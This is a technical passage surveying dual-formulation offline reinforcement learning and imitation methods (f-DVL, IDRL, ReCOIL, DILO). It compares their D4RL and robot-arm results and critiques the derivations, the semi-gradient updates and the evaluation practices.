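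The practical algorithm departs from the derivation in other ways. When it extracts the policy, it weights actions by an exponential of $Q-V$ whichever divergence it used for $V$, although the derivation gives an exponential ratio only for KL. It also cuts off the $\chi^2$ conjugate at zero. Sikchi and colleagues report that this improved performance, but the cut-off version averages 71.8 over the 12 tasks in their comparison, compared with 72.8 for a version that keeps the negative values.

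### Results on D4RL

Sikchi and colleagues trained f-DVL on 18 main tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets for simulated robots, using 7 random seeds per task. The table shows the normalised returns averaged by type of task. IQL is an earlier method with a hand-designed implicit maximiser.

| Tasks | CQL | IQL | XQL, rerun | f-DVL, $\chi^2$ | f-DVL, total variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
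| Locomotion (9) | 77.6 | 77.0 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 77.6 |
| AntMaze (6) | 50.6 | 63.0 | 28.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 |
| Kitchen (3) | 48.2 | 53.3 | 48.6 | 60.0 | 61.3 |
| All 18 | 63.7 | 68.4 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 68.4 |

f-DVL clearly improves on the rerun of XQL, mostly on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and XQL's training often crashed. Sikchi and colleagues also say that f-DVL outperforms other earlier methods, which is true on some tasks but not on average. The total-variation version ties with IQL overall. It is better on the Kitchen tasks and worse on AntMaze.

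Results on individual tasks vary more. On kitchen-partial, the total-variation version of f-DVL scores 70.0 and CQL scores 49.8. On antmaze-umaze-diverse, the two f-DVL versions score 50.4 and 48.4, while CQL scores 84.0. A later paper from the same group lists CQL at 43.4 on that task without explaining the difference, so it is unclear whether f-DVL does worse than CQL on it.

XQL's published scores average 72.9 on these tasks, compared with 56.0 in the rerun. On antmaze-medium-diverse, the published score was 67.8 and the rerun scored 0.0. Sikchi and colleagues found that the original paper had reported the best average return reached at any point in training, rather than the usual return at the end of training. Finding the best point requires testing the policy in the environment throughout training, which an offline learner cannot do.

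### What semi-gradient updates change

About half of the 17 algorithms, including IQ-Learn, CQL and XQL, fit the framework only with semi-gradient updates. f-DVL also uses these updates, which change the solution an algorithm reaches.

The residual contains both $V(s)$ and $V(s')$. In the full problem, setting the derivative with respect to each $V(s)$ to zero gives back the flow constraint, and the arrivals in that constraint come from differentiating $V(s')$. A semi-gradient update treats $V(s')$ as fixed, so the arrivals disappear. These methods usually also replace the starting states with all the states in the dataset. With the equal weighting that later analyses use, the remaining condition is

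$$\sum_a w(s,a)\,d^O(s,a)=\sum_a d^O(s,a)$$

The ratios can therefore shift probability between actions in a state, but they keep the frequency of visits to each state the same as in the data. In the flat, with $\alpha=1$ as before, the ratios on the left become 0.59 for staying and 1.41 for switching, and the ratio on the right is 1. The resulting policy has a return of 8.64, but these ratios give an estimate of 8.18, the return of the original data.

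Two groups found this problem independently. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that semi-gradient dual methods learn a ratio of action probabilities rather than a ratio of visitation distributions. Sikchi, Niekum and Zhang are co-authors, so the paper partly corrects their own earlier work. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same result and say they had it in a 2024 submission. In their tests on small random environments, averaged over 300 runs, the full-gradient method OptiDICE satisfied the flow constraint, while f-DVL and XQL violated it.

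The implicit maximiser still works, because its proof already treats the $Q$ values as fixed. The ratios also still define a valid policy. Kim and colleagues show that this policy is close to the solution of a different problem, which penalises unusual actions instead of unusual visits. But the exact link to the original objective is lost, and the ratios can no longer be used to estimate a policy's return. The policy-gradient property of dual-Q also assumes that $Q$ solves the full problem. *Dual RL* lists AlgaeDICE as a semi-gradient method, so this property may not explain AlgaeDICE's stability in the comparison with SAC.

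The lost estimates matter when a robot has to keep something harmful, such as collisions, below a limit. Kim and colleagues measured the root-mean-square error in estimated returns on three simulated D4RL robots. With the uncorrected ratios, the error was 90.6 on Hopper, 87.6 on HalfCheetah and 111.6 on Walker. A second optimisation that recovers how often the policy visits each state reduced the errors to 20.7, 26.4 and 9.2. Their corrected method was the only one they tested that stayed within the limit on all 38 tasks of a safety benchmark.

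### Why not use the full gradient?

Full-gradient methods keep the guarantees but usually perform worse on large problems. *ODICE* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) splits the update into a forward gradient, taken through the current state's value, and a backward gradient, taken through the next state's value. The two can conflict because neural networks give similar values to neighbouring states, so *ODICE* keeps only the part of the backward gradient that is perpendicular to the forward one. Xu and colleagues say that the strength of this part is hard to tune. Kim and colleagues find that *ODICE*'s ratios fall between action ratios and visitation ratios.

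Kim and colleagues offer another reason for the gap in performance. The full problem can give zero weight to every action in a state that the optimal policy avoids, so weighted cloning learns nothing there. A semi-gradient solution always gives some action there a positive weight. In small environments, however, well-tuned methods of all three kinds performed about equally.

### Iterative Dual-RL

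In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues assumed extra expert data and trained a discriminator to tell it from the offline dataset. They then used the discriminator's output to weight behaviour cloning. This simple method beat strong offline algorithms on average, which suggested that accurate visitation ratios would be valuable if one could learn them without expert data.

Their method, Iterative Dual-RL (IDRL), first learns action ratios with semi-gradient updates. It then solves a second dual problem for the ratio of state visits and multiplies the two ratios. In the flat, the state ratios are 0.75 on the left and 1.06 on the right, which gives the correct return of 8.64. IDRL then deletes every transition with a weight of zero and repeats the process on the rest. The penalty then keeps the policy close to better data than before, so with each round the policy can move further from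 the original behaviour. After the last round, IDRL produces the policy by weighted cloning.

The table averages the D4RL scores that Xu and colleagues report. SQL is an earlier semi-gradient method.

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze | Kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQL | 83.2 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| ODICE | 84.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| IDRL, one round | 73.2 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| IDRL, filtering by action ratios | 56.8 | 51.3 | 67.8 |
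| IDRL, full method | 90.8 | 80.3 | 74.8 |

The corrected ratio improves the policy only when IDRL filters the data repeatedly. One round scores below SQL on all three groups. Filtering by action ratios can cut a good trajectory into pieces, and Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to overestimated values where the pieces end. The full method still loses on some tasks. On walker2d-medium-replay it scores 84.4, while Diffusion-QL, which uses a more flexible policy, scores 95.5. The extra rounds also lengthen training, and Xu and colleagues warn that IDRL may generalise poorly from small datasets.

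## ReCOIL and DILO: imitation with the help of suboptimal data

IDRL uses the rewards recorded in mediocre data to improve on that data, but offline imitation has no rewards. The learner has a few expert recordings and usually a much larger suboptimal dataset of states and actions from other policies, which range from random to mediocre.

Suboptimal data are useful because the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it, which is the reason *DexDICE* (2026) gives for their use in offline imitation methods. In the two-room flat, the expert never stays on the left, so its recordings don't show what happens then. A recording of a poor policy that stays on the left for a while and then switches shows that the delay does no lasting harm and that switching still works. A learner can use that recording to recover from the same mistake.

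### Estimating a ratio

SMODICE, which Ma and colleagues published in 2022, uses suboptimal data by rewriting the KL divergence. If $d^S$ is the visitation distribution of the suboptimal data, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^E)=-\mathbb{E}_d\!\left[\log\frac{d^E(s,a)}{d^S(s,a)}\right]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^S)$$

Minimising this is the offline reinforcement learning problem from the previous section, with the logarithm of the ratio as the reward and the suboptimal data as the reference. Actions that are more common in the expert data than in the suboptimal data get a positive reward. The method estimates the ratio by training a discriminator to distinguish the two datasets. If the discriminator is trained on equal amounts of each and gives an action a 90% chance of coming from the expert, the ratio is 9 and the reward is 2.2. ORIL, an offline version of GAIL, also trains a discriminator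 and uses its output as the reward for an existing offline algorithm.

The rewriting assumes that the suboptimal data include every state and action that the expert visits. Suppose a task has one state and two actions, the expert always takes A, and the suboptimal data contain only B. The ratio for A is 1/0, so both the reward and the penalty for taking A are infinite. For the expert's policy, the right-hand side is then infinity minus infinity, although the true divergence is zero. A trained discriminator would still output finite numbers, but they would mostly depend on how long it had been trained.

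### Mixing the data into both sides

Sikchi and colleagues designed ReCOIL (Relaxed Coverage for Off-policy Imitation Learning) to avoid this ratio. It adds the suboptimal data to both sides of the comparison:

$$\min_\pi\ D_f\big(\beta d^\pi+(1-\beta)d^S\ \big\|\ \beta d^E+(1-\beta)d^S\big)$$

The weight $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Both mixtures contain the same added part, so they are equal only when the learner matches the expert.

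In the one-state example with $\beta=0.5$, the target mixture is half A and half B. A learner that takes A with probability $p$ has a mixture of $p/2$ A and $1-p/2$ B, and the $\chi^2$ divergence is $(1-p)^2$. This is 1 if the learner never takes A, 0.25 if it takes A half the time and 0 if it always does. Adding the expert's recordings to SMODICE's suboptimal data would fix the ratio for A, which would become 2, but the reward for B would still be minus infinity because the expert never takes B.

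The dual derivation turns the matching problem into one over $Q$ that needs only samples from the two datasets. With $\chi^2$, it becomes

$$\max_\pi\min_Q\ \beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^S,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[Q(s,a)]\big)+\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\big[(\gamma Q(s',\pi)-Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

Here "mix" is the target mixture, and $Q(s',\pi)$ is the average score of the policy's actions in the next state. The bracketed terms raise the scores of the expert's actions and lower those of the policy's actions in the suboptimal states. The squared term keeps each action's score close to $\gamma$ times the score of what follows. If an action on the expert's path scores 100 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, an action that leads directly back to it should score about 90, and one two steps away about 81. $Q$ is therefore a score for getting to where the expert goes, not an expected return.

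This formula differs slightly from the derived one. With the true starting states, the derived formula lowers the policy's scores in the expert's states, and the suboptimal data appear only in the squared term. Sikchi and colleagues follow common practice by replacing the starting states with recorded ones, and then write the whole term as an average over suboptimal states. The result is easier to interpret but no longer matches the mixtures exactly.

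### The three training steps

ReCOIL first updates $Q$ with the objective above, using $\gamma V(s')$ as a fixed target in the squared term. This is a semi-gradient update, so the exact guarantee is lost here as well. Since nothing stops the expert's scores from growing, the working code pulls them towards 200 instead of simply raising them. (The printed formula has a minus sign in front of this squared distance, which would push them away from 200, so it is probably a misprint.)

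The next step fits $V$ with an implicit maximiser, as f-DVL does. With $z=(Q-V)/\tau$, where $\tau$ sets how cautious the estimate is, the paper prints the loss as the average of $e^z+z$. This has no minimum, because raising $V$ always lowers it. The XQL loss in the paper's own appendix has the opposite sign on the linear term, which gives

$$\min_V\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\big[e^{z}-z\big]\quad\Rightarrow\quad V=\tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{Q/\tau}\big]$$

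For the earlier example of ten equally likely values from 1 to 10, this gives 8.2 at $\tau=1$ and 6.3 at $\tau=5$. The loss is the same exponential one whose instability f-DVL was designed to remove. Sikchi and colleagues kept it for ReCOIL because it performed especially well in imitation, and they clipped it to stabilize training.

The last step is weighted behaviour cloning on both datasets, with weights that grow exponentially with $Q-V$.

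### Offline tests

Each method learned from one expert demonstration and a suboptimal dataset from D4RL. For the walking and running tasks, this dataset had about a million steps of random or medium-quality behaviour. For the hand tasks (Pen, Door, Hammer and Relocate), it had human recordings or "cloned" data, which come largely from a policy trained to copy people. Each suboptimal dataset also contained 30 or 200 unlabelled expert trajectories. Sikchi and colleagues trained ReCOIL with 7 seeds per task. Each row of the table shows normalised returns averaged over four tasks.

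| Suboptimal data | ORIL | SMODICE | Cloning all the data | ReCOIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random + 200 expert | 52.7 | 103.6 | 9.9 | 104.3 |
| Random + 30 expert | 18.4 | 40.9 | 10.3 | 81.3 |
| Medium + 200 expert | 56.8 | 54.2 | 67.5 | 99.6 |
| Medium + 30 expert | 37.2 | 45.4 | 60.3 | 81.9 |
| Hand, cloned + 30 expert | −0.9 | −0.3 | 10.0 | 90.2 |
| Hand, human + 30 expert | −0.5 | −0.7 | 99.6 | 106.4 |

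ReCOIL has the highest average in every row, but not the highest score on every task. With random data and 30 expert trajectories, it scores 76.9 on HalfCheetah, while SMODICE scores 2.3. On Walker with the same kind of data, SMODICE scores 107.2 and ReCOIL scores 83.2.

Plain cloning does almost as well as ReCOIL on the human hand data, scoring 103.7 on Door against ReCOIL's 104.7. This is probably because the human datasets are small, so the 30 expert trajectories make up much of the data. On Door with cloned data, plain cloning scores about 0 and ReCOIL scores 102.8. This result is more convincing because the method has to find the good behaviour among a lot of bad behaviour.

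Sikchi and colleagues attribute SMODICE's failures to poor coverage or an overfitted discriminator. Poor coverage cannot explain all of them. On Walker with 200 expert trajectories, SMODICE scores 105.9 when the rest of the data are random but 2.6 when they are of medium quality, although the expert trajectories cover the same behaviour in both cases. Medium-quality walking looks more like the expert's, so the discriminator may be less able to tell them apart. On Hammer, the SMODICE policy nearly copied the expert but gripped the hammer too loosely and could not recover.

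The comparison with SMODICE may also be uneven. The group's next paper lists SMODICE among methods that do not see the expert's actions and reports some of the same scores for it. If SMODICE used only states in these tests, it had less information than ReCOIL.

### How arbitrary can the data be?

Sikchi and colleagues say ReCOIL can imitate from "arbitrary" off-policy data. That is true of the matching objective, which has the right optimum whatever $d^S$ is. But in the benchmark experiments, every suboptimal dataset contained at least 30 expert trajectories, so the results don't show how ReCOIL performs without any. Cutting the number from 200 to 30 lowered ReCOIL's average score by 23 points with random data and 18 with medium data. Sikchi and colleagues also assume that the labelled demonstrations are good, and list this as a limitation.

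Their performance bound shows what the data still have to provide:

$$J(\pi^*_\delta)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{4}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\,\delta R_{\max}}{\kappa}}$$

Here $\pi^*_\delta$ is the best policy that spends at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of its discounted time on states and actions found in either dataset, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward implied by the learned values, and $\kappa$ measures the curvature of the training objective. The suboptimal data no longer have to cover the expert's behavior, but the two datasets together must cover what the learner will do. One demonstration covers little more than its own path, so the rest of the coverage must come from suboptimal data near that path.

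The bound is weaker than it looks. It applies to a $V$-based version of ReCOIL that the researchers did not test, in the limit where $\beta$ approaches 1 and the suboptimal data have almost no weight. It also assumes the objective is strongly convex in $V$, but this is impossible as stated because adding the same constant to every $V(s)$ leaves the objective unchanged. Fixing $V$ at one state would remove that obstacle, but the published proof does not do so.

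Sikchi and colleagues showed the effect of coverage more directly in a small experiment. They gave each method a known policy and had it estimate that policy's visitation distribution from recordings. ReCOIL's estimate was exact when the recordings covered everything the policy did. In a grid world where the recordings did not, its estimate was only roughly right, but much closer than those of SMODICE and IQ-Learn.

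### Reading a reward off Q

ReCOIL trains without a reward, but one can calculate a reward afterwards from the learned scores:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',\pi)\big]$$

Sikchi and colleagues compared this with the true reward on D4RL datasets that mix medium and expert trajectories. They totaled both over each trajectory, and the correlation between the totals was 0.98 on Hopper and 0.92 on Walker.

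These figures are less informative than they seem because runs on both tasks end when the robot falls. Better runs therefore tend to last longer, so even a constant reward per step could correlate well with the true total. Sikchi and colleagues say that correlation is not the right measure and that many rewards would explain the same expert behavior. They did not train a new policy on the recovered reward or try the reward in a changed environment, so the test does not show that the reward is reusable.

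There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. With the $\chi^2$ divergence, the exact solution for a given policy satisfies

$$r(s,a)=2\left(1-\frac{m^\pi(s,a)}{m^E(s,a)}\right)$$

Here $m^\pi$ is the learner's mixture and $m^E$ is the target mixture. In the one-state example, when the learner takes A half the time, the reward is 1 for A and −1 for B. Once the learner always takes A, both rewards are 0. The ideal reward therefore flattens as the learner succeeds, as in the ranking game. The working algorithm differs from the ideal one, and its pull towards a score of 200 on the expert's actions may keep its reward informative, though nobody appears to have tested this.

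### DILO: imitation without the expert's actions

ReCOIL needs the expert's action at each step, which a video does not record. *A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets* (Sikchi, Chuck et al., CoRL 2024) extends ReCOIL's approach to demonstrations that contain only states or images. The suboptimal data still include the learner's own actions.

Earlier methods used an extra model to deal with the missing expert actions. Some trained an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that led from one state to the next, and then trained the policy to imitate the predicted actions. Others trained a discriminator on states. In both cases, errors in the extra model carry over into the policy.

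DILO (Dual Imitation Learning from Observations) uses the fact that the next state already contains information about the action. It scores pairs of consecutive states instead of states and actions. The objective has the same mixtures as ReCOIL's:

$$\begin{aligned}\min_V\ &\beta(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[V(s,s')]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\big[f_p^*(\gamma V(s',s'')-V(s,s'))\big]\\&-(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^S}\big[\gamma V(s',s'')-V(s,s')\big]\end{aligned}$$

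Every term in the objective uses only two or three consecutive states, so DILO doesn't need the expert's actions. The objective also has no inner policy to optimise, so it is a plain minimisation. DILO then clones the actions in the suboptimal data, weighting each by $e^{\tau V(s,s')}$, so the actions that moved the robot as the expert would have moved count most. It uses ODICE's orthogonal gradient instead of a semi-gradient. Because the weight depends on where an action happened to lead, a risky action that turned out well would get too much credit in a highly random environment.

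On simulated tasks like ReCOIL's, with 5 seeds, DILO did well despite having less information. With random data and 30 expert trajectories, it averaged 93.0 on the four walking and running tasks, compared with 45.3 for SMODICE and 81.3 for ReCOIL. With medium data and 30 expert trajectories, it averaged 67.8 and ReCOIL 81.9. (The comparison with ReCOIL is not entirely clean. On HalfCheetah with random data and 200 expert trajectories, the DILO paper gives ReCOIL 47.7, while the original paper gives 80.2.)

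These simulations do not fully test learning without expert actions, because the suboptimal data again contained expert trajectories with their actions. A harder test used recordings of a robot arm from the Robomimic collection, with 50 action-free expert demonstrations and no expert trajectories in the suboptimal data. Working from images and mixed-quality human data, DILO lifted a cube in 94% of attempts and SMODICE in 40%. When the task was moving a can, DILO succeeded in 15% of attempts and SMODICE in 2%. BCO, which uses an inverse dynamics model, never succeeded on either task.

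Sikchi and colleagues also tested DILO on a real robot arm at an air hockey table. The arm hit a moving puck in 9 of 10 trials with DILO, 4 with SMODICE and none with BCO. With a stationary puck and 20 demonstrations, the results were much closer, with DILO succeeding in 8 of 11 trials, BCO in 7 and SMODICE in 5. In six tests of moving an object past obstacles, DILO succeeded in 47 of 60 trials, BCO in 36 and SMODICE in 6. Some demonstrations came from people moving their own hands, tracked by an overhead camera. This works because DILO compares positions that look the same for a hand and a robot. It would not work directly on ordinary video of a person, which Sikchi and colleagues list as a limitation.

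### Later tests and rivals

Poole and Lee (2026) independently tested ReCOIL in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, which appeared in July 2026 and examined whether imitation learners reach a goal in the way the demonstrator intended. In their navigation tasks, the good demonstrations followed a particular path, and the imperfect ones circled the goal without reaching it. ReCOIL was the strongest of the four existing methods, but it still strayed into forbidden areas, and it did worse as the share of good demonstrations fell.

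Their remedy is to have a person mark recorded actions as good or bad and add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log\tau(s,a)\big]$$

In the standard setting, $\tau$ is 10 for an action marked bad and 1 for an action without feedback, so the penalty for a bad action is about 2.3 times the probability of taking it. If the recorded action is marked good, the penalty applies to all the other actions. Adding this penalty to ReCOIL reduced the share of steps that broke the rules by up to 92% on one path and 67% on another. The reduction was smaller on the path that the imperfect recordings rarely followed. Poole and Lee conclude that such recordings must be somewhat relevant to the intended behaviour, which agrees with the coverage requirement in ReCOIL's bound. They also tried using the feedback as a reward for the lab's offline method, f-DVL, but this worked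 much less well. All their tasks had discrete actions, and only the navigation feedback came from a person.

Other recent methods make different assumptions. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does not need a labelled expert dataset. It trains a classifier to predict who recorded each action and uses the differences between people to infer which actions are good. It also needs to interact with the environment and query an expert at least once. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the labels and runs offline reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for optimal data and 0 for the rest. *PROF* (2025) uses a language model to write the reward as code. It matches or beats SMODICE in its tests, which take their baseline scores from an earlier paper. PROF was not compared with ReCOIL, so these results do not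 show which of the two is better.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that offline methods using expert data alone need an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the possible expert policies, if one assumes only that the learner can represent the expert's value function. Asking the expert for advice during training removes this problem. The theorem does not cover learners that also have suboptimal data, so it leaves open how far such data could replace the expert's advice.

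The lab has also used unlabelled experience to prepare for tasks that nobody has specified yet. *RLZero* (2024), presented at NeurIPS 2025, builds on a behavioural foundation model, which learns a large family of policies in advance from experience without rewards. Given a description in words, RLZero picks a suitable policy with no further training, whereas ReCOIL and DILO have to train again for each new set of demonstrations.
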